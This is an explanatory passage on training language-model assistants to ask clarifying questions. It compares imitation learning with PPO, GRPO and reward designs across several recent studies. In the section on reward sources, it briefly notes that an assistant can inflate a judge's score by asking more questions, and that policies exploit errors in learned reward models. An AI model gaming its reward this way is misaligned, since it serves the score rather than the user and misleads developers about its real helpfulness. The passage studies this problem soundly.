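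Ortega and colleagues propose a remedy that requires an expert during training who knows the goal, while the assistant does not. At each turn, the assistant predicts what the expert would do, then takes its own action. The expert reveals what they would have done, and the loss depends on the probability the assistant gave to the expert's action. Because the assistant's own actions now fill the history and vary independently of the goal, the network learns not to treat them as evidence about the goal.

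The procedure resembles DAgger but solves a different problem. DAgger becomes less useful as the imitator gets better at predicting the expert, whereas self-delusion remains however large the network is and however many recordings it learns from. Fixed recordings also can't replace the expert. If the assistant writes one script where the recording contains the other, the rest of the recording no longer fits. Switching to a recording that contains the assistant's script doesn't work either, because its user may have had a different goal. Ortega and colleagues left this as an open problem.

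Even a successful remedy would not change the first reply. The corrected imitator in effect picks a goal at random, according to the current probabilities, and does what the expert would do for that goal. In the duplicates example, its first guess is still split 60–40 and is right 52% of the time. It will recover from a wrong guess sooner, but it will not ask what the user wants, because the expert it copies never needs to.

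### Demonstrators who share the assistant's ignorance

Both problems disappear if the demonstrator sees only what the assistant will see. Suppose that uninformed demonstrators write the script for near-duplicates 40% of the time. They do so equally often for both kinds of user, because they can't tell them apart. The factor P(a | θ) is then 0.4 for either goal and cancels out of Bayes' rule:

0.4 × 0.4 / (0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.4

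The script has told the imitator nothing about the user, as it should. The two formulas agree, and training on fixed recordings is enough.

Demonstrators who don't know the goal also have a reason to ask. If all of them ask, they average 0.9, and so does a perfect imitator. Developers can collect such data by giving the goal to one person, who plays the user, and having a second person reply without seeing it. This takes two people per conversation, and the second must not have any other source of information that the assistant will lack, such as the customer list itself.

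A demonstrator's ignorance isn't enough to guarantee a good demonstration, because people may guess when they could ask, as most of the 100 experts did in the earlier example.

### Do the demonstrations contain questions?

Early evidence comes from research on grounding, the work speakers do to make sure they understand each other. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) counted clarifying questions, follow-up questions and messages that only acknowledge what the other person said. They took 100 human conversations from each of three settings: emotional support, English lessons and appeals for charity. For each message from the supporter, teacher or fundraiser, they gave GPT-3.5 the preceding conversation and had it write a replacement.

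On average, GPT-3.5's messages were 77.5% less likely than the human messages to contain one of these acts. In the emotional support conversations, about 3% of the human supporters' messages were clarifying questions, and none of GPT-3.5's were.

To find out whether training was responsible, Shaikh and colleagues applied SFT to an open model, Mistral 7B, on UltraChat, a dataset of synthetic conversations. At ten points during training, they measured how well the model's grounding acts agreed with those of the human supporters. More SFT did not change this agreement. Further training with DPO, which learns directly from preference judgments, reduced it.

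The assistant asked a question in only about 12% of the UltraChat conversations. A model that imitates such data has little chance to learn when to ask, so the flat result reflects the dataset more than SFT. Telling GPT-3.5 to ask more questions did not solve the problem either. Follow-up questions rose from 11% to 42% of its messages, well above the 28% for humans, and its few clarifying questions still did not come where humans asked theirs.

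GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B are long outdated, so those rates don't describe current assistants. A later paper, *Clarification Is Not Enough* (Su and Healey, 2026), tested demonstrations that do contain questions. It applied SFT to Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using conversations about company finances in which the assistant asks about ambiguous requests and answers clear ones. Before training, the models almost never asked. Afterwards they asked on 68% and 71% of the ambiguous turns, and they answered directly on nearly as many of the clear turns as before. SFT can therefore teach a model to ask questions and, on this dataset, when to ask them.

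When the trained models rightly asked a question, Llama went on to give the correct final answer only 28% of the time, and Qwen only 18%. Su and Healey conclude that using the user's reply is now the harder part. But some of those failures occurred before the model had a useful reply. The simulated user gave the missing fact only if the model's question matched the one in the dataset, and otherwise returned "irrelevant", so a model could be right to ask but fail because it asked the wrong thing.

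### IntentRL: better on recordings, worse with a live user

In *IntentRL*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) compared SFT with reinforcement learning for teaching a model which questions to ask. They studied deep research, where an AI agent may browse for half an hour before it delivers a long report, so a misunderstanding at the start wastes the whole run. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to question the user first. A second model then rewrites the request using the answers and passes it to the research agent.

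Luo and colleagues began with 50 detailed research tasks from a benchmark that includes criteria for grading each report. A language model removed the details from each request and kept them as the user's hidden intents. It added more intents from the grading criteria, such as whether the user wants a comparison of companies or a profile of each. Another model arranged possible questions in graphs, where an answer to one question makes others relevant. Different routes through the graphs gave 371 sequences of intents, which the model turned into practice dialogues with 2,347 turns in total.

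Luo and colleagues trained the model in two stages, using only these dialogues in the first. In the second, they had the trained model talk to a simulated user, added the resulting conversations to the data, and trained the original model again on the mixture. They ran both stages once with SFT and once with GRPO, the model-free algorithm that compares several attempts at one task.

The offline test gave each model a conversation from a held-out set of dialogues and scored its next question. The score adds twice the question's similarity to one of the intents due at that point to as much as one point for asking a single thing at a time, so the maximum is 3. In the live test, the model asked a simulated user nine questions about each of 50 new tasks. Precision is the percentage of its questions that matched a hidden intent, and recall is the percentage of hidden intents that it uncovered.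 (One passage of the paper defines these two the other way round, but its discussion of the results uses them in this sense.)

SFT scored higher than GRPO on the offline test, but with the live simulator it did worse, both at finding out what the user wanted and in the quality of the final reports. The table gives the GRPO version's scores and the results when Luo and colleagues left out parts of its training. Without any clarifying questions, the research agent's reports scored 39.39.

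| GRPO training | Offline question score | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | Report score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 2.43 | 36.44 | 27.49 | 43.65 |
| Without the second stage | 2.43 | 22.89 | 20.30 | 42.89 |
| Without penalties for repetitive or irrelevant questions | 2.43 | 12.67 | 15.78 | 41.96 |
| Without the first stage | 1.65 | 16.22 | 15.97 | 39.81 |

Three versions have the same offline score but very different live results, so a good score on recorded conversations is a poor guide to how a model will do with a live user. In the offline test, the model continues from a history written by a competent questioner, while in the live test it has to continue from its own questions, including the bad ones. After the first stage alone, the GRPO model drifted off topic in later turns and repeated a question even after the user had called it redundant. Compounding error therefore also affected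 reinforcement learning when it trained only on recordings.

Luo and colleagues attribute SFT's weakness to memorization. At most points in a conversation, several questions would be useful, but a recording contains only the one its writer chose, and SFT raises the probability of that question. GRPO's reward compares the model's question with every intent due at that point and counts the closest match, so it rewards a question that matches any of them.

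That explanation is plausible, but it also means the two methods learned from different information. GRPO's reward draws on the list of hidden intents, while SFT uses only the dialogue. The penalties in the second stage also use the same similarity checks as the simulated user in the live test, and they account for much of GRPO's success there, as the third row shows. SFT has no comparable signal that a question was bad. The result is good evidence that imitating these dialogues prepared the model less well for this simulator than GRPO with this reward did. It doesn't show how much of the gap would remain if SFT used better-chosen questions.

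The dialogues may also have had the flaw described at the start of this section. The model that wrote them had a list of the user's intents in the order they would come up, so it could ask about things that an assistant without the list would have no reason to suspect. An imitator could learn the form of those questions without learning which one to ask a given user.

### Empower: imitating only the predictable part

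*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) changes what the assistant imitates. The assistant completes code while a programmer types, and it sees the code so far but not the problem the programmer is solving. Ordinary SFT would train it on whatever the programmer wrote next, including decisions that depend on the problem. The paper's method, Empower, ends each training example before the text becomes hard to predict.

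Training starts from a finished program cut at a random point. The program's tokens are ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and so on, and the cut comes after token n. The target is the next i tokens, where i is the largest number for which

−log₂ π̂(ℓₙ₊₁, …, ℓₙ₊ᵢ | ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ) < η

Here π̂ is the probability a language model assigns to the continuation, and η is a threshold the developers choose. In the experiments, π̂ came from the assistant before training. The left side grows with every token, so the rule keeps adding tokens until the probability of the whole continuation falls to 2^−η. With η = 0.32, that limit is 0.80.

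Suppose a programmer wants to remove exact duplicates and has typed the beginning of a function name. The probabilities below are invented to illustrate the rule.

| Next part of the program | Its probability | Probability of everything so far | −log₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rest of the function's name | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| The list of inputs | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.10 |
| An empty set for rows already seen | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.26 |
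| A comparison of whole rows | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.99 |

The target ends after the third part, before the comparison, which depends on which of the two meanings of "duplicates" is used. The assistant learns to leave the comparison to the programmer. A program for near-duplicates would differ only from the fourth part on, so it would give the same target. The rule removes the part of the demonstration that depends on what the programmer knew and the assistant did not.

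The name comes from a measure called empowerment, which is roughly how much a person's next action influences what happens later. Ellis and colleagues define it as the mutual information between the programmer's next token and the future text, or how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It can't exceed the uncertainty about the next token, so writing an easily predicted token gives the programmer little influence, and the assistant may as well write it. But a token that is hard to predict may also give little influence. A variable name, for example, can be hard to predict without affecting what the program does, and the rule still makes the assistant stop there.

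#### Results with simulated programmers

Although Ellis and colleagues designed the method for text written by people, the programs in these experiments came from a language model. The model that later played the programmer wrote one attempted solution to each of 4,138 programming problems, and the researchers kept the incorrect attempts too. In the tests, this programmer could accept or reject each suggestion and then add up to ten tokens of its own, for at most 50 rounds. The table gives the percentage of 554 new problems that the programmer and assistant solved together. SFT-10 and SFT-20 are copies of the assistant trained on the next 10 or 20 tokens after each cut.

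| Simulated programmer | Assistant | Untrained | SFT-10 | SFT-20 | Empower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 | 6.2 | 7.0 | 17.6 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-8B | 9.2 | 10.1 | 8.6 | 17.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-14B | 8.6 | 10.1 | 8.8 | 17.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.0 | 10.4 | 9.7 | 28.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B | 18.3 | 15.2 | 16.7 | 21.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-14B | 16.1 | 16.5 | 14.5 | 24.9 |

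Empower was best in every row, with standard errors of about two percentage points or less. The paper's abstract reports an average gain of 192% over an SFT baseline, but the gains over SFT-20 in the table average about 107%. They range from 31% to 191%, and only the fourth row is close to 192%.

Fixed-length SFT often did no better than leaving the assistant untrained, and with the Llama programmer it usually did worse. Shorter suggestions don't explain Empower's lead, since SFT-10 also learned to make short ones. Varying the length doesn't explain it by itself either, since the assistants that Ellis and colleagues trained on targets of random length (1 to 30 tokens) solved only 11.2 to 15.6% of the problems with the Llama programmer.

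Acceptance rates were a less reliable guide. The Llama programmer accepted 54% of the untrained Llama assistant's suggestions when Ellis and colleagues capped them at ten tokens, compared with 32% of Empower's. Yet with the untrained assistant, the programmer solved only 15.6% of the problems. Ellis and colleagues therefore also used a score that counts only correct programs and discounts each one by how much the programmer had to read and write. Empower led on that score in every pairing too. Their tables don't include a programmer working alone, so they don't show whether the weaker assistants helped at all.

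#### The study with 18 people

The study with real programmers compared Empower with the untrained Llama-3.1-8B with suggestions capped at 20 tokens, and did not include an SFT assistant. The widely quoted 78% preference is therefore not evidence that people prefer Empower to ordinary imitation.

Each of the 18 participants worked on one of two small Python problems, first alone for 25 minutes and then with each assistant for 15 minutes. The order of the assistants was random, and neither participants nor researchers knew which was which. Fourteen participants said they would enjoy using Empower more. The *p*-value of 0.015 for this result corresponds to a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.03. Eleven found Empower's suggestions more relevant, which could easily be due to chance.

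| Average | Empower | Untrained, capped at 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Participants accepted a larger share of Empower's suggestions but fewer in total, about 17 each compared with about 21 by these averages. They seem to have liked an assistant that interrupted them less and left less to clean up. The reported results don't include how often or how quickly they solved the problems.

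Ellis and colleagues also used a different threshold. After a pilot, they set η to 4, which lowers the limit on the probability from 0.80 to 0.06. With that limit, the target in the invented example above would continue past the comparison of whole rows, so an assistant trained this way can still learn to guess there. The study and the simulations therefore tested the same idea at very different levels of caution.

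#### The choice of target

Empower and the SFT baselines imitate the same programs, so the differences in the simulations come from where each target ends. The untrained assistant already assigned high probability to the Empower targets, so it had little new code to learn from them and probably learned mostly when to stop. This is strong evidence that imitation itself did not cause the SFT baselines' poor results. Su and Healey's results support the same conclusion, since the outcome there also depended on what the demonstrations contained.

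Code completion also suits imitation better than chat does in one respect. A suggestion disappears from the text if the programmer rejects it, so the assistant's guesses stay in its input only when the programmer has approved them. A chat assistant's wrong reply stays in the conversation, where it can lead to self-delusion.

Stopping early works in an editor because the programmer writes the next line anyway. In a chat, a user who asked for a script that removes duplicates would receive one that ends just before the comparison. The assistant would need to recognize that point and ask a question there. To learn this, it needs either demonstrations that contain such questions or a reward for asking them.

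## How model-free reinforcement learning trains an assistant

Reinforcement learning can train an assistant to ask questions even if none of its demonstrators asked any. For this to work, the assistant must sometimes ask questions during training, and the reward must account for the results of asking.

### The policy gradient

In each training cycle, the policy produces some attempts, and a scoring rule gives each one a return. An update then raises the probability of actions in attempts that beat a reference score and lowers the probability of actions in the rest.

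To derive the update, let *h* stand for one whole conversation together with the goal behind it, P(h) for its probability and R(h) for its return. The average return J is the sum of P(h) · R(h) over all possible conversations. A small change in the network's weights alters the probabilities but not the return of any given conversation. The slope of a probability equals the probability times the slope of its logarithm, so

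∇J = Σ P(h) · R(h) · ∇log P(h)

where ∇ means the slope with respect to the weights. The right side is an average over conversations, which developers can estimate from a sample.

P(h) is a product of the probabilities of the goal, the user's messages and the assistant's tokens. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only the assistant's tokens depend on the weights:

∇log P(h) = Σₜ ∇log π(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

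Here the sum covers only the assistant's tokens, because the user's probabilities have dropped out. Training therefore needs replies from a user but no model of how the user produces them, which is why the method is called model-free.

Subtracting a reference score *b* from every return doesn't change the average slope, because probabilities always sum to 1, but it does reduce noise. Without a reference score, if all returns lie between 0 and 1, every sampled attempt with a positive return becomes more likely, including the poor ones, and only the differences between these increases favor the better attempts. The difference R − b is the advantage A. Averaging A · ∇log π over the sampled tokens gives an estimate of the slope. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) describes this estimate as the most common one.

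Suppose an assistant answers the duplicates request with the script for exact duplicates half the time, the script for near-duplicates a quarter of the time, and a question the other quarter. After a question, it always writes the right script. Its average return is 0.625, which serves as the reference score. One step of size 1, applied directly to the raw scores, changes each reply's score by its probability times its advantage.

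| First reply | Probability before | Average return | Advantage | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script for exact duplicates | 0.500 | 0.6 | −0.025 | 0.495 |
| Script for near-duplicates | 0.250 | 0.4 | −0.225 | 0.237 |
| Question | 0.250 | 0.9 | +0.275 | 0.268 |

SFT uses the same slope, ∇log π, but computes it on the expert's text and weights every token equally. Jiang and colleagues rewrite SFT as reinforcement learning on the policy's own replies. The reward is 1 divided by the reply's probability if the reply matches the expert's exactly, and 0 otherwise.

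That division makes a large difference for rare replies. If a policy asks a question once in 1,000 attempts, SFT on a demonstrated question raises the probability immediately. Reinforcement learning can raise it only after the policy happens to ask a question, and the chance of that in 64 attempts is only 6%. This is one reason developers usually run SFT first.

Training is model-free if the algorithm doesn't plan using a model of the user's next message. It can still use a user simulator, as long as it only draws replies from it, as it would from a person. It can also predict the return, as PPO does. The language model itself may have learned a lot about how users react, but training is still model-free because the term describes the algorithm, not what the network has learned.

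### PPO: reusing attempts safely

Producing a conversation takes much longer than updating the weights once, so developers want the model to learn as much as possible from each batch of attempts. After the first update, however, those attempts come from a slightly older version of the policy. Schulman and colleagues found that repeated updates on the same attempts often change the policy so much that they ruin it.

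PPO limits the change. Let ρ be the probability that the current policy gives a token, divided by the probability it had when the policy wrote the token. PPO maximizes the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) · A)

where clip replaces any ρ below 0.8 with 0.8 and any ρ above 1.2 with 1.2. If a token had probability 0.25 and a positive advantage, PPO pushes it up to 0.30, where ρ reaches 1.2. Beyond that point the expression no longer grows, so the push stops. A token with a negative advantage stops falling at 0.20 in the same way. If other updates have moved a token in the wrong direction, the minimum selects the unclipped term, and the token still gets pushed back.

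Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling scores so that 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best result. The average score was 0.82 with clipping, at most 0.74 with a penalty on large policy changes instead, and −0.39 with neither.

PPO usually takes its reference score from a value function, a second network that predicts the return from the current point in the conversation. In the duplicates example, a good value function would predict 0.625 before the first reply. If the assistant asks, it receives a penalty of 0.1, and the predicted return rises to 1 because it now knows which script to write. The advantage of asking is therefore −0.1 + 1 − 0.625 = 0.275. Writing the right script one turn later has an advantage of 1 − 1 = 0 because the prediction was already 1, so the credit goes to the question that made success possible.

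Training a good value function is difficult. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, notes that the value function is typically about as large as the policy, which adds considerably to memory and computation. The reward also usually arrives at the last token, which makes it hard to predict the return accurately at every earlier token.

### GRPO on the duplicates example

GRPO drops the value function. It samples a group of attempts at the same task and calculates each attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward, then dividing the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It uses the same clipping as PPO.

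Suppose the policy makes four attempts at the duplicates request, and the user's goal is the same in all four. Two attempts are scripts for exact duplicates, one is a script for near-duplicates, and one is a question followed by the right script. If the user means exact duplicates, the average reward is 0.725 and the standard deviation is 0.42. If the user means near-duplicates, the average is 0.475 and the standard deviation is 0.48.

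| Attempt | Reward if exact | Advantage if exact | Reward if near | Advantage if near | Average advantage (60/40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script for exact duplicates (twice) | 1 | 0.65 | 0 | −1.00 | −0.01 |
| Script for near-duplicates | 0 | −1.72 | 1 | 1.10 | −0.59 |
| Question, then the right script | 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.61 |

Asking doesn't have the highest advantage in either group, because a correct guess always scores 0.1 higher. Asking does better than guessing only when training averages over many users who type the same request but mean different things. If every simulated user in training meant exact duplicates, GRPO would teach the assistant to guess.

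Dividing by the standard deviation also distorts the comparison slightly. Without the division, the average advantages would be −0.025, −0.225 and 0.275, the same as in the policy-gradient example. The division gives more weight to groups whose rewards differ less, which here moves the average advantage of guessing "exact" closer to zero.

The 0.9 for asking assumes that the assistant always writes the right script once it has the answer. If it does so only with probability *q*, asking earns an average of *q* − 0.1, which beats the best guess only if *q* is above 0.7. The models that Su and Healey trained were right far less often than that after a well-placed question. At that accuracy, reinforcement learning in this example would teach a model to stop asking before it had learned to use the answers.

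The model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt gets the same reward, because every advantage is zero. Some developers therefore discard these groups. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), which trains models on mathematics problems, keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer.

GRPO usually needs more attempts per task than PPO because it compares each attempt only with its group, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 attempts per question and updated the policy only once per batch, so ρ was still 1 when the update was calculated and clipping had no effect. Its 7-billion-parameter model improved from 46.8% to 51.7% on the MATH benchmark.

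### Staying close to the starting model

Both algorithms often include a penalty for moving away from the starting model, usually the model after SFT. In PPO, developers typically subtract this amount from the reward at each token:

β · log(π(token) / π_start(token))

If the policy gives a token probability 0.5 where the starting model gave 0.2, and β is 0.04, the penalty is 0.04 · ln 2.5 = 0.037. The average of this logarithm over text the policy generates is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model. *DeepSeekMath* moved the penalty from the reward to the loss, which keeps it out of the advantage calculation.

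The penalty is mainly meant to keep the policy from exploiting errors in a learned reward model, which may give high scores to odd text that people would dislike. It also slows the discovery of new behavior. *Reasoning Curriculum* omits the penalty to encourage exploration, and so does *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which also trains on mathematics. Both check answers by rule, so they have no learned reward model for the policy to exploit. An assistant that has to learn to ask questions may also need to move far from a starting model that rarely asks them.

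### Where the rewards come from

The algorithms work with any numerical score for an attempt. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) distinguishes between training with scores from a learned judge and training with scores from a program, such as a unit test or an exact-match check.

For the duplicates request, a test could run the script on a customer list and compare the output with the correct one. This takes little compute and gives the same result every time. But the correct output depends on what the user meant, so whoever writes the test has to decide on the hidden goal in advance. A test can also distinguish useful questions from useless ones only by checking the script that follows.

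A language-model judge can grade things that a program can't check, such as tone or whether a question made sense. But its grades depend on its instructions. If the judge has instructions to give top marks for asking all relevant questions, an assistant can raise its score by asking more questions.

A learned reward model, as in RLHF, can score any text with little compute, but training then optimizes for the reward model's mistakes as well as its correct judgments. Developers usually train reward models on comparisons between outputs for the same prompt. *DeepSeekMath* argues that this suits GRPO, which compares outputs within a group.

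Many projects add several of these rewards together, and the weights determine how much asking a question lowers the total. *Personalized Deep Research Query Refinement with Graph-Scaffolded Evidence Grounding* (2026) trains an assistant to question users before a long research task. Its reward gives a weight of 1 to finding out what the user wants, and subtracts 0.04 for asking and 0.08 for repetition or for asking several things at once. In *Reasoning While Asking* (2026), the model rewarded only for helpfulness asked more than any other version tested, although its answers also became more accurate.

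### Single-turn and multi-turn training

In single-turn training, the assistant writes one reply, the scoring rule grades it, and the attempt ends. If the rule treats the reply as a finished answer, a question earns 0 because it contains no script. The same four attempts then have these average advantages:

| Attempt | Average advantage, replies scored alone | Average advantage, whole conversations scored |
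|---|---|---|
| Script for exact duplicates | 0.37 | −0.01 |
| Script for near-duplicates | 0.09 | −0.59 |
| Question | −0.83 | 0.61 |

GRPO would remove a model's existing habit of asking questions. A person or a judge grading single replies might still prefer the question, but would have to guess what it would lead to.

In multi-turn training, the conversation continues after the assistant's first reply. *MIMESIS* (2026) describes a typical setup with GRPO. The developers train a user simulator and then freeze it. The assistant has several complete conversations with the simulator for each task, and GRPO compares their rewards. As in SFT, the developers mask the user's side of the conversation. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) also uses a fixed simulator and GRPO, but the assistant chooses at each turn whether to think, ask or answer, and receives a reward for every turn.

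### Crediting one turn for a later result

When each conversation in multi-turn training receives only one score, GRPO can't separate good actions from mistakes, because it gives every token in the conversation the same advantage. Suppose an assistant writes the wrong script, the user complains, and the assistant fixes it. If that conversation scores above average, training raises the probability of the mistake as well as the fix. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of this problem, describes the opposite case, in which dozens of correct actions are penalized as much as the one wrong action that preceded them in the third turn.

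Over enough attempts, these errors tend to cancel out, because a wrong script appears more often in conversations that fail. But longer conversations contain more decisions that could have caused the result, so training needs more attempts to separate their effects.

PPO's value function is one remedy, if it predicts well. Another remedy is to compare attempts that have reached the same situation. According to *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (2026), several recent methods do this for agents that use software. Such comparisons are harder in chat, where two conversations rarely contain the same words. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) keeps GRPO's advantage for the whole conversation and adds a second advantage for selected turns, based on how the return from each of those turns compares with the group's average.

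### CollabLLM: scoring a reply by its simulated futures

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *COLLABLLM*, give each reply its own score by simulating what could happen next. A user simulator and the assistant continue the conversation from that reply for up to two more exchanges, and they do so three times. The average grade of the three resulting conversations is the reply's multiturn-aware reward. The grade is

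task score − min(λ × tokens, 1) + judge's score

The task score compares the latest solution with a reference answer. The middle term penalizes the amount of text that the user has to read and write. In the coding and mathematics tasks, the penalty is 0.5 per 1,000 tokens and reaches its maximum at 2,000 tokens. For documents, which vary more in length, it is 0.1 per 1,000 tokens. The last term is a language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how well the assistant engages with the user.

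One of the paper's examples resembles the duplicates request. A user asks for a function that splits a text file into words with NLTK, a Python library. One reply is a complete function that also converts everything to lower case and removes common words, which the user didn't ask for. The other reply asks how the user wants the text split. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the function. Both replies got 0 on the task score alone, because the function was wrong and the question wasn't an answer. The question scored much higher when the scoring looked two or three turns ahead.

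Looking ahead in this way is close to planning with a model of the user, but it happens only when the reward is calculated during training. The algorithms that use the reward can still be model-free, and the finished assistant doesn't simulate users before it replies.

#### Four ways of training on the same reward

Wu and colleagues first generated 500 conversations for each of three tasks, with GPT-4o playing the assistant and GPT-4o-mini the user. They gave the simulated user the goal and instructed it to begin with vague requests and sometimes make mistakes. At every turn, they sampled several assistant replies, ranked them by the multiturn-aware reward and continued the conversation from the best one.

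They then trained Llama-3.1-8B in four ways. SFT trained the model to imitate the best replies, and offline DPO trained it on pairs of higher- and lower-ranked replies. PPO started from the SFT model, and online DPO started from the offline DPO model. In both, the assistant wrote new replies and the simulation scored them. The baselines were the same Llama model without this training, with and without a prompt telling it to ask clarifying questions.

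In the tests, GPT-4o-mini again simulated the user. Documents were scored with BLEU, which measures how much their wording overlaps with that of a reference text. The other two tasks were programming problems and difficult mathematics problems.

| Assistant | Documents (BLEU) | Code (% of tests passed) | Mathematics (% correct) | Interactivity (documents / code / mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
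| Untrained | 32.2 | 9.3 | 11.0 | 46 / 22 / 44 |
| Untrained, told to ask | 35.0 | 11.0 | 12.5 | 62 / 34 / 46 |
| SFT | 35.2 | 11.7 | 13.5 | 68 / 42 / 58 |
| PPO | 38.5 | 14.0 | 13.0 | 78 / 41 / 52 |
| Offline DPO | 36.4 | 12.3 | 15.5 | 82 / 47 / 50 |
| Online DPO | 36.8 | 13.0 | 16.5 | 92 / 52 / 60 |

Wu and colleagues report that task performance rose by an average of 18.5% over the better baseline. This relative gain corresponds to 1.8, 2.0 and 4.0 points for online DPO. If the mathematics test used all 200 problems that the paper describes, a 4-point gain is eight problems, which could easily be chance. Interactivity improved much more, but a judge's rating of interactivity was also part of the training reward.

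A separate experiment gives better evidence for looking ahead. On the document task, Wu and colleagues compared rewards that included one, two or three simulated future turns with three rewards based only on the immediate reply. Looking ahead improved the documents, shortened the conversations and raised interactivity. One of the immediate rewards had the same components as the multiturn-aware reward, so the advantage over that version came from the simulated turns.

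After training the model on coding, Wu and colleagues also tested it on both ambiguous and clear questions about short stories. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the untrained model. But it also asked on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. So the model's habit of asking carried over to the new task better than its judgment about when to ask.

#### The user study

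In the study with people, 201 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk each wrote a document with CollabLLM, the untrained model, or the untrained model prompted to ask questions. They chose a topic, noted rough ideas, and then had at least eight exchanges with the assistant. They rated the interaction every three exchanges and the document at the end, both from 1 to 10.

| Result | CollabLLM | Untrained model |
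|---|---|---|
| Rated the document good (at least 8) | 91.4% | 88.5% |
| Rated the document very good (at least 9) | 56.9% | 39.3% |
| Found the assistant highly engaging | 63.8% | 42.6% |

People also finished 10.4% faster with CollabLLM than with the untrained model, and 15.6% faster than with the model prompted to ask questions. One participant complained that the prompted model kept asking the same questions. In at least one conversation, CollabLLM similarly asked for information the participant had already given.

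The paper's headline figure is a 17.6% increase in user satisfaction. This appears to be the gap between 56.9% and 39.3% in the table, so it is in percentage points and covers only the highest ratings. The percentages are consistent with groups of 58 and 61 people, which would make the gap borderline statistically significant. The study included no assistant trained on immediate rewards, so it supports CollabLLM's training as a whole but doesn't isolate the effect of looking ahead.

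### Using the user's next turn as feedback

Simulating how a conversation might continue takes a lot of computation, since each candidate reply may need six additional exchanges. In *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (August 2026), Zhao, Wen and colleagues instead use feedback-aware credit assignment (FACA), which treats the user's next message, already part of the conversation, as evidence about what the assistant has just done.

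Each time the simulator writes a message, it also labels what the simulated user is doing. The assistant sees only the message. FACA converts the label to +1 if the user confirms something, supplies a detail that the assistant asked for, or ends the conversation satisfied. It assigns −1 if the user asks for an explanation, challenges a proposal or has a change of mind, and 0 if the message is vague. It then compares the reactions at the same turn across a group of conversations, using GRPO's formula, and calculates

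advantage of a turn = advantage of the whole conversation + 0.5 × advantage of the reaction

All tokens that the assistant writes between two user messages, including its calls to software tools, receive this value.

Suppose a user means near-duplicates, and all four attempts from the GRPO example end with the right script because the user corrects the wrong ones. If only the final result counts, all four score 1, so GRPO gives each an advantage of 0 and the model learns nothing from them. FACA still distinguishes between them by the user's reactions. The user challenges the two scripts for exact duplicates (−1), confirms the script for near-duplicates (+1) and answers the question (+1). The first turn therefore gets an advantage of −0.5 in the two attempts that began with the script for exact duplicates, and +0.5 in the other two. When the calculation also includes users who mean exact duplicates,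 the first turn's average advantage is 0.37 for asking, −0.03 for guessing "exact" and −0.32 for guessing "near".

#### Results

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B as customer-service agents that talk to users and change records in a database. Both models first went through SFT on 1,580 example conversations. They then trained copies of each model either with GRPO on the final outcome alone or with FACA. Both methods used the same simulator, tasks and settings, with three separate runs each. Training covered airline and retail tasks, and the tests, from the τ-bench family, added telecom and banking, for a total of nine task sets. A program checked the final state of the database. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, and its last two columns give the averages for the two telecom sets and for the other seven.

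| Model | Training | All nine sets | Telecom | The other seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | SFT only | 22.7 | 15.8 | 24.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | SFT, then GRPO on the outcome | 34.7 | 30.3 | 35.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | SFT, then FACA | 40.6 | 47.4 | 38.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | SFT only | 25.4 | 9.2 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | SFT, then GRPO on the outcome | 42.5 | 38.5 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | SFT, then FACA | 52.7 | 83.2 | 44.0 |

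The advantage over GRPO was 5.9 points for the smaller model and 10.2 for the larger one, and it appeared in all three pairs of runs at both sizes. But almost all of the larger model's advantage came from the telecom set. On the other seven sets, the difference was 0.4 points.

Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because telecom customers can see whether the help worked. In these tasks, the agent guides the customer through changes to a phone's settings, and the customer reports what happened. In other domains, much of the work happens in a database that the customer can't see, so the customer's next message contains less information about whether the agent acted correctly. The explanation fits the pattern, but Zhao and colleagues didn't test it by varying what customers could see.

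Zhao and colleagues tested whether the content and timing of the reactions mattered, in single runs with the smaller model. FACA solved 39.4% of the tasks, compared with 34.7% for GRPO on the outcome alone. FACA's score fell to 33.9% when they assigned each reaction to the wrong turn, 32.7% with random positive and negative labels, and 15.1% with the signs reversed. The benefit therefore didn't come simply from giving different turns different advantages.

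In 39% of the smaller model's training groups and 31% of the larger model's, all eight attempts succeeded or all eight failed, so the outcome alone provided no signal. FACA can still provide a signal in these groups if the reactions differ.

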